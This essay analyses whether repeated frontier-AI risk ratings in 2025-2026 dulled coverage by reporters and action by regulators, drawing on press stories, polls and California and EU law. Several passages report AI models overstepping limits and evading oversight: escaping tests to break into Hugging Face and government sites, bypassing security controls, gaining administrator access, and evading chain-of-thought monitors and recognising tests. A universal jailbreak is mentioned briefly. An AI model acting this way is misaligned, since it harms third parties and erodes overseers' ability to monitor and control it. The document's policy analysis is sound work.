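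The rating competed with more news on launch day, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. The Next Web (2026) observed that this claim got most of the attention. Ruberry's Semafor article, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), still reported the rating in its second paragraph. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had both in its headline. The headline of Fadilpašić's TechRadar article (2026) said that OpenAI had warned about Astra's hacking ability and "releases it anyway".

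Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) put AGI in the headline and opening, and the Critical rating in a background section further down. Two days earlier, Axios had put the rating in the second paragraph. By launch day, Axios had already reported the rating and had something newer to report. The change was too quick for months of repetition to explain.

### The same rating in November

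OpenAI used the Critical rating again for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work that it released to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. The title and section headings of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* cover the model's abilities, alignment and uses for defenders, but do not mention a rating. Bot Mutiny, a small blog, did put the rating in its headline, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), though it acknowledged that it had read OpenAI's announcement and not the system card.

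GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Both were rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the number of models with that rating had risen from one to four in eleven weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in AI self-improvement. That rating was new, so it should have stood out to reporters if they were only skipping old news.

Four outlets covered the launch in much the same way, with headlines about new models, professional work or lower costs: Newsroom America, the technology sites SiliconANGLE (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*) and GCN (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and Android Authority (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The table compares their stories with three of the September ones.

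| Date | Article | Subject of the headline | First mention of a risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Axios | Limits on Astra's cyber tools | Second paragraph |
| 1 September | Forlini, Fortune | Limits on Astra's cyber tools | Eighth paragraph |
| 3 September | Ruberry, Semafor | Phased launch | Second paragraph |
| 17 November | Newsroom America | Performance and cost | Seventh of eight paragraphs |
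| 17 November | Riley, SiliconANGLE | Professional and everyday work | Ninth paragraph |
| 18 November | Keverenge, Android Authority | Doubts about a cheaper upgrade | None |
| 19 November | Rojas, GCN | Launch of two models | About halfway through |

Fortune in September and SiliconANGLE in November mentioned the rating at about the same point in their articles, so position alone is a poor guide to how much attention it received. The articles differed more in subject. Fortune included the rating in a story about danger and restricted access, while SiliconANGLE mentioned it as one of many facts about a product.

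Android Authority covered both launches. Its September article explained the Critical rating and said many readers would not find it reassuring. Keverenge's November article discussed performance, price and early testers' complaints but did not mention any rating.

The High rating in self-improvement did get some coverage. Newsroom America and Rojas both reported that it was a first. EconoTimes put it in the headline of a separate two-paragraph story on 18 November. Less than an hour earlier, the site had published *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), which mentioned prices in the headline and the new cyber safeguards below it.

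None of the three articles that reported the new rating explained what a model must be able to do to receive it. In September, Axios, Fortune and Android Authority had each described in a sentence what a Critical model could do.

The articles also did not address some fairly obvious questions. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying "externally" at High in self-improvement, which leaves open whether it had already used such a model inside the company. Keverenge reported that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux told unhappy testers that the company had made substantial changes to the models in the last three or four days before launch. She treated this as a matter of product quality, which it was, but a reporter interested in the ratings might also have asked whether the safety tests covered the final versions.

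### Why the November coverage was quieter

The November stories look like the work of reporters who have grown used to risk ratings. Three ratings appeared in one familiar format, two of them were old, and few reporters singled out the new one. But this may be partly because of how OpenAI presented the models.

In September OpenAI had announced the Critical rating on its own, held a briefing and delayed a release. Its post *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work and lower costs. Cybersecurity is the fifth of the post's seven section headings, and safety is the sixth. A journalist working quickly from the post would naturally write about work and prices. The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of how it contains, tests and monitors its models. The title didn't suggest that there was a new rating.

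The new rating was also harder to turn into a story. Readers can easily picture an AI breaking into a well-defended browser and see why it matters. Faster AI research is more abstract, and its dangers depend on what the research produces. A reporter who had just covered a Critical rating may also have thought High sounded less serious.

Reporters did keep some safety news in their launch stories. Riley and Rojas both reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Riley wrote that the model had fallen short on staying within its scope and authorization, and he put this in the paragraph just before the Critical rating. Unlike another Critical rating by November, the cancellation was an event with a date and a consequence.

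Competing news is a fairly weak explanation for how little attention the launch stories gave the ratings. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, obtained through Anthropic's Claude, appeared the same month. But most of the launch stories came out on 17 and 18 November, before the shares began trading, and they omitted or played down the ratings. The other news could more easily have displaced later articles about what the new rating meant.

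On 1 December, a follow-up story, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), reported results from AISI's hardest simulation of an attack on a hardened corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. The rating hadn't changed since the launch, but an independent result gave reporters something new to write about. The result was also better evidence than the rating, because one model rated High and two rated Critical had attempted the same task.

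### How one specialist reads a system card

Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card, published four days after the launch, opens with "We have to stop meeting like this." Mowshowitz explains that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as expected, so he tries to skip those parts and cover what is new and important.

His response to the ratings is brief. He answers "To be expected" to OpenAI's statement that the models are its most capable yet in cybersecurity. He calls the High rating in self-improvement "also to be expected", at least in terms of underlying capability, and praises OpenAI for admitting it instead of dodging. He acknowledges the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with the rating but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

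Mowshowitz is much more worried about the rest of the card. OpenAI reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz had expected this too, but he adds, "Still, holy hell." He sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this, and he expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that, for now, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

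Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, even though both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and he argues that tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them, while aligning the models gets harder. A reader who looked only for changed scores would have missed this concern.

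Mowshowitz had predicted the ratings, so he learned little from them and spent his effort on parts of the card that might change his mind. This is close to the selective reading that is optimal under rational inattention theory. His indifference to a rating is therefore poor evidence that he has stopped scrutinizing the model.

One remark about biology suggests that a high rating in one category can lower concern about others. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, and he writes that he would be more worried "if we were not already Critical in Cyber". That may be sensible, since a Critical model should come with stronger security and closer monitoring. But protections against hacking differ from protections against biological misuse, and a reader who relaxed too much could miss a real change in biological risk.

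Few people know the earlier system cards well enough to tell which results in a new one are surprising. A specialist may, but a general reporter with an hour to write the launch story has to rely on OpenAI's summary and headings. If both skip a rating, the specialist may have moved on to the monitoring results and the reporter to the price.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Political scientists have a standard account of how public interest in a problem fades. The economist Anthony Downs (1972) set it out in five stages in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about whether Americans' new concern for the environment would last. At first, a problem worries experts but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem. In the third stage, they learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from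 what causes the problem. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged, frightened of thinking about the problem, or bored. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, although the agencies and programmes set up at the height of concern often survive.

Downs thought that problems likely to go through this cycle share three features: most people do not suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes them, and they are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI risk fits the first two fairly well. Few people have suffered the catastrophic harms that the ratings concern, and AI developers, their investors and users all benefit from more capable models.

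Downs's theory fits the events of 2026 badly. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August. Each was a new event that reporters could cover without caring about the previous rating. Under Downs's theory, interest would decline only once such events stopped or became boring themselves.

The order of the stages doesn't match very well either. The November stories paid a good deal of attention to the drawbacks of safety measures. EconoTimes and Newsroom America both reported that the tighter cyber safeguards would restrict some legitimate security research. That resembles the stage at which people realize what a solution would require them to give up. But Axios and Fortune had raised the same problem on 1 September, when the first Critical rating was news, so awareness of the drawbacks came on the same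 day as the alarm.

Downs's cycle describes attention to one rating better than attention to AI risk as a whole. The Critical rating got its own announcement and headlines in September, but by November it was a routine line near the end of launch stories. Downs also expected a problem to get more attention on average after the cycle than before its discovery. Routine mentions are still more coverage than the rating had before OpenAI created it, and they give reporters a starting point when something goes wrong.

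Eighteen months is too short to test the theory properly. Downs described changes in public mood that can take years, and a few weeks of quieter coverage could be either the start of a long decline or a pause before the next incident.

### What polls can and cannot show about ratings

American concern about AI was high before the run of ratings began. In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said it made them more excited than concerned. Respondents could also say they felt both equally.

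The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, so most of the rise happened before either OpenAI or Anthropic had issued an elevated designation. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a likelier cause. Pew's question is also too broad to distinguish people worried about engineered pathogens from those worried about jobs, schoolwork, fake videos or bad advice from chatbots.

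Trust in AI companies was also low. In a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University asked about businesses in general and found that the share of Americans who trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

Neither question measures whether people believe a company that warns about its own model. Two people who distrust OpenAI equally might react to a Critical rating in opposite ways. One might dismiss it as advertising, while the other might take it more seriously, reasoning that a company with a motive to reassure the public would admit to a danger only if it had strong evidence.

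All of these surveys took place before OpenAI's first High rating, in July 2025. They can serve as a baseline for later polls, but they can't show whether the 2026 ratings raised concern or dulled it. A later rise in concern would be hard to attribute to the ratings, because the Hugging Face intrusion and ordinary experience with AI could also have caused it.

A poll about awareness would have to name a rating and ask whether people had heard of it. Some respondents say yes to almost anything, so a careful pollster would also ask about an invented rating. Suppose 20% said they had heard of OpenAI's Critical tier and 12% said they had heard of a tier that does not exist. If people who didn't know the real tier guessed at the same rate, true awareness would be

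(0.20 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 9%

These numbers are made up, but they show how actual awareness could be less than half what it seems. Repeating the question after each major launch would show whether awareness was rising or falling. If awareness had never risen far above zero, most of the public could not have grown tired of the ratings, because they would hardly have encountered them.

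## Whether regulators still act

Regulators did much more about frontier AI in the second half of 2026 than in the year after the first elevated designations. Most were reacting to incidents, especially the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and few of their public actions began with a risk rating. The early ratings had also prompted little official action, so it is hard to argue that repetition made regulators less responsive.

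### What a rating sets off in law

Four legal arrangements matter most for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic rate: California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and a voluntary US government review. None of them requires an official to do anything when a developer rates a model High or Critical.

The table separates duties that apply automatically from decisions that officials make. An automatic duty applies to a developer's tenth model just as it did to the first, even if nobody in government is still interested. But an official who has become accustomed to High ratings can leave a discretionary power unused.

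| | What brings a model under it | Automatic duties for the developer | Left to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk results with each release; report critical incidents | Whether to investigate or sue |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Whether to demand documents, run tests or require changes |
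| New York's RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Whether to sue |
| US pre-release review | The choice of the National Security Agency's director, and the developer's consent | None | Which models to review and what to ask for |

SB 53 gives a developer's rating the most legal force. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes how it will respond when a model reaches one. The developer must comply with that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Once OpenAI rates a model High under its own thresholds, the safeguards it has promised for High models therefore become a legal duty. OpenAI can change the promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within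 30 days.

The law also helps make ratings routine. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. Since January 2026, it has been illegal for such a developer to withhold these results to avoid tiring readers with another High rating.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office does not have to publish anonymized incident totals until 2027. Officials may therefore be scrutinizing developers in ways the public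 cannot see.

The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an evaluation can follow insufficient documentation or an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, and that the Commission can demand access to the model's source code. A Critical rating might give the panel a reason to send an alert, but it does not start an evaluation by itself.

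The AI Office still depends indirectly on developers' judgement. Martino Lena points out that it has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the law. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. A developer that sets its thresholds too high can have complete documents and still underrate how dangerous its models are.

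The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explained California's law in October 2025, when New York was still considering its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, but its effective date was 1 January 2027, so it could not have required any official to respond to the 2026 ratings.

The US review relies most heavily on discretion. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The National Security Agency's director uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and nobody outside the government can check those tests. OpenAI's rating may influence the director's decision, but a model that its developer rated below High could also qualify. The Next Web reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

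### The first ratings and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Regulators had few relevant powers when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI first rated a product High in July. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules until August 2026. A lack of formal action on the 2025 ratings would therefore be poor evidence that officials were indifferent.

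A California state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, four months before the first ASL-3 announcement, so the ratings did not prompt the bill, although the early ones may have helped it pass. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

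The clearest case of a rating leading to a demand for official action came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

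OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a developer needs these safeguards only when High cyber abilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Its proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

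Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before releasing the model.

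OpenAI's reply seems inconsistent with its usual approach to uncertainty, which is to treat a model as High when it cannot rule out that the model has a High ability. Here it could not measure autonomy properly, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy and so avoided an additional duty. The proxy tests may have been convincing, but the dispute depended on expert judgement inside the company, which outsiders could not check.

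The legal position was also less favourable to OpenAI than the word "ambiguous" suggests. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The separate penalty for failing to follow a framework has no such exception. If a court had read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI's good faith would not have been a complete defence.

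California's Attorney General is the only official who can sue under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it.

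California's Attorney General received a public complaint in February about protections against models acting on their own. The High cyber rating was new then, so repeated ratings could not explain a slow response. Five months later, other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, though that does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5

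Officials reacted more visibly to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced without a risk tier, than they had to OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that within weeks of the April announcement, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. It also reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States were worried. Anthropic had given only American organizations and Britain's AISI access to the model, and the foreign agencies feared this put them at a geopolitical disadvantage.

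Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos explains the foreign reaction better than a warning about the model's abilities would. A central bank that believed Mythos could find flaws in any operating system had reason to want access so it could fix its own systems. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone with a High rating, the bank might have worried more about attackers, but it would have had no complaint about access. Britain was in a better position than most countries because AISI could test Mythos for itself.

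Amodei's meeting with senior officials that April is uncertain evidence of concern about Mythos, because Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that the dispute had begun when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After the meeting, President Trump said that a deal for military use of Anthropic's models was "possible".

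Government agencies had uneven access to Mythos. According to Transformer, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model despite the Pentagon's label, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access. An agency without access could take Anthropic's warning seriously and still be unable to test it.

Transformer judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that spring, nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI rated it High but released a version to the general public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users while letting vetted users do more.

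AISI tested GPT-5.5 and its safeguards. It found the model to be the most capable yet on individual cyber tasks, and its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. AISI was unable to run the tests needed to verify the final configuration.

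AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 was real scrutiny, since it found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded. But AISI had no power to delay the release until it had tested the fix. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he allowed that it might well be. He objected to AISI's limited authority, not to any lack of interest. AISI had also examined Mythos, and it tested OpenAI's next family of models, GPT-5.6, before their release in July, when a High cybersecurity rating was already familiar.

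### After the Hugging Face intrusion

The ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol had been public since 26 June, but the strongest official reaction came after OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about what they called its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and warned that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also quoted press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several simultaneous evaluations.

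The letter was about how OpenAI had run its tests, and a High rating provides little information about that. Some officials described the danger more loosely. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday warned about powerful systems "released without sufficient safeguards", although the intrusion had occurred during an internal test.

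SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to a Politico report summarized in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures no one can fall outside all of these categories.

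The automatic duty in California's SB 53 did not apply to the year's most important confirmation of a cyber rating. An automatic duty stays in force when regulators' attention declines, but it covers only the cases written into the law. On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or under evaluation. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise confidential information.

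California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used other powers. He announced a formal investigation in September and, at the end of the month, an investigative subpoena to OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 30 September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

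By then, the intrusion was one of many incidents. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models, which in some cases had bypassed security controls. The models had also gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States. Officials would have had reason to act on these events even if OpenAI had never published a risk rating.

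### The federal government's response

That autumn, the Trump administration chose a nonbinding agreement in which OpenAI and other developers promised more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball cites Semafor's report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the first draft of the commitments before the companies met the president. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would still have to make them more specific. An agreement that the industry helped to draft can be useful, but it is weaker scrutiny than a demand for documents.

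The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it had begun over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

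The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include a company's public statements about safety. It appears to be mainly concerned with incidents and safeguards, but a risk rating could become relevant if a company publicly rated a model High while its internal tests pointed to Critical. The FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so it is less likely to be a reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion alone.

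### Astra's review in September

The US government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters there was "nothing they came back saying you need to change". The Next Web called this weaker reassurance than it sounded, because the launch did not require government approval.

Brockman's account is consistent with several kinds of review. The agencies may have tested Astra thoroughly and agreed that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They may have run out of time, or decided not to ask for changes they could not enforce. Nobody has published the tests that would help distinguish these possibilities. Astra did receive official attention while OpenAI was issuing elevated ratings every few weeks, but the Critical rating may not have been the reason, because the National Security Agency's director chooses which models to cover.

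Other political news that day had even less to do with the rating. Ruberry reported that two members of Congress had introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which she called largely symbolic. The bill fits the wider anxiety about frontier AI that she described among experts, technology leaders and the public. She also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed its ban on Mythos. That ban came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so counting it as a response to a dangerous capability would exaggerate how much such warnings influence officials.

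Europe had only begun to use its new powers by then. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests came seventeen days after OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but only three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. The new powers are the likelier explanation for the timing, since the requests went to several providers.

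### The November lawsuits

In November, two lawsuits cited AI companies' own warnings as evidence against them. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Because the plaintiffs are private groups, their case is better evidence of public pressure than of regulators' attention.

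A few days later Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of the state. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit began with the Hugging Face intrusion, but the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

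The complaint cites OpenAI's warnings as evidence that it knew the danger. It alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and then tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in an environment with known weaknesses. A published High rating could support the same claim. A sixth High rating may give a reporter nothing new, but it can strengthen a prosecutor's argument that the company had ample notice.

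This also gives OpenAI a possible defence, because a company that rates a model High and then takes the precautions its framework requires can argue that the rating shows care. The state's case depends on its claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

According to the complaint's heading, Bonta sued under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. California's unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could also argue in this case that OpenAI broke SB 53. But relying on older, broader laws makes sense given the gap that the July incident had exposed in SB 53.

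The case also shows how a company can slow an investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, several weeks of official scrutiny produced little the public could see because the company resisted, not because officials had lost interest.

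### GPT-6.2 and the California proposals

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with its new High rating in AI self-improvement. The next day, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

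Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered the report behind the proposals before OpenAI published its rating, so the rating did not cause the report, despite the close timing. His officials had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office to write it, which they could not have done overnight. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, along with growing concern about companies using AI to build AI. OpenAI's rating came from the same trend.

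The proposals would reduce the role of developers' own ratings. The state would set baseline standards for every AI company, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are recommendations, so California still depends largely on the thresholds that developers choose.

European officials were also paying attention to incidents and self-improvement that month. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 16 November, the day before GPT-6.2's release, the AI Office briefed an advisory group on recent AI developments, including the automation of AI research, so officials were discussing the subject of the new rating before OpenAI issued it.

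AISI gave GPT-6.2 its most direct official scrutiny. By the beginning of December, it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the same simulated network attack as the model's predecessor.

### What prompted officials to act

The table lists the most likely trigger for each of the main official actions. Some actions had more than one cause, and officials do not always publish their reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Likeliest trigger |
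|---|---|---|
| February | California declines to say whether it is investigating GPT-5.3-Codex | A rating, through the Midas Project's complaint |
| April | White House officials meet Amodei | A withheld release and the Pentagon dispute |
| Spring | AISI tests GPT-5.5 | AISI's regular testing of frontier models |
| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI | An incident |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first requests for information | New legal powers |
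| By 3 September | US government reviews Astra | An official's choice, perhaps influenced by the rating |
| September to November | California investigates and sues OpenAI | Incidents |
| October | FTC confirms subpoenas and demands testimony | Mainly incidents |
| November | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents |
| 18 November | California proposes state standards | Incidents and concern about self-improvement |

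Only the case in the first row clearly began with a rating, and even then a watchdog had to base a complaint on it. Unlike ratings, incidents gave officials an identifiable victim, a possible breach of existing law and specific questions to ask. A state attorney general can ask who was monitoring a test on a particular night, but it is less clear what to demand from a company that has truthfully reported a model's abilities and appears to have the required safeguards.

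Regulators also act on harms that the ratings do not cover. Transformer reported that Florida had sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a shooter used ChatGPT to plan an attack at Florida State University. In June, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT and disregard for safety warnings (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Official attention to AI can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to catastrophic-risk ratings, so a count of investigations would be weak evidence of whether officials read the ratings.

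Detecting fatigue would require comparing official responses to similar ratings over a period when regulators' powers stayed the same and no major incident occurred. The record from 2025 and 2026 doesn't allow this comparison. Public responses to the first ratings were few, so they could not have declined much, and by the time ratings became frequent, both the laws and the news had changed. The 2026 record is evidence against the stronger claim that repeated designations made governments passive about frontier AI.

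A narrower kind of fatigue could still exist. Officials busy investigating last summer's intrusions may not have opened the GPT-6.2 system card. From outside, this would look the same as boredom with ratings, but the remedy would be more staff rather than the clearer label that might get a bored regulator to respond.

### Limited staff and powers

Lack of capacity explains much of the early inaction at least as well as fatigue does. In November 2025, six months after the first ASL-3 announcement, California's Attorney General was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). Three months later, his office received a complaint that depended on whether proxy tests can measure long-range autonomy. Lawyers would need technical help to answer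 that question, however much attention they gave it.

Transformer reported that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was in line to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, until the Commerce Department changed its mind when he was already joining. The job then reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The change came in the same weeks as GPT-5.5's release and the debate over Mythos.

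Europe's AI Office was also still building its capacity to test models. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Around the same time, the Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' advice on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. In November, the Commission was still working out some of the methods for testing a Critical model, though it had gained the legal power to do so in August.

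Officials who mainly lacked authority or staff should have become more active soon after getting them, even as ratings grew more common, whereas officials who were mainly tired of ratings should have left a new law unused. The AI Office made its requests in August, three weeks after its powers began, which fits a lack of capacity better than fatigue. California's case is harder to interpret, because its office had time to hire technical staff during the same period in which the Hugging Face intrusion gave it a stronger reason to act.

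The two explanations can also reinforce each other. An agency that can examine only a few models a year has to choose among them, and a High rating does not help it choose when every flagship model has one. A better-staffed agency could examine them all, so it would not need the rating to choose among them.

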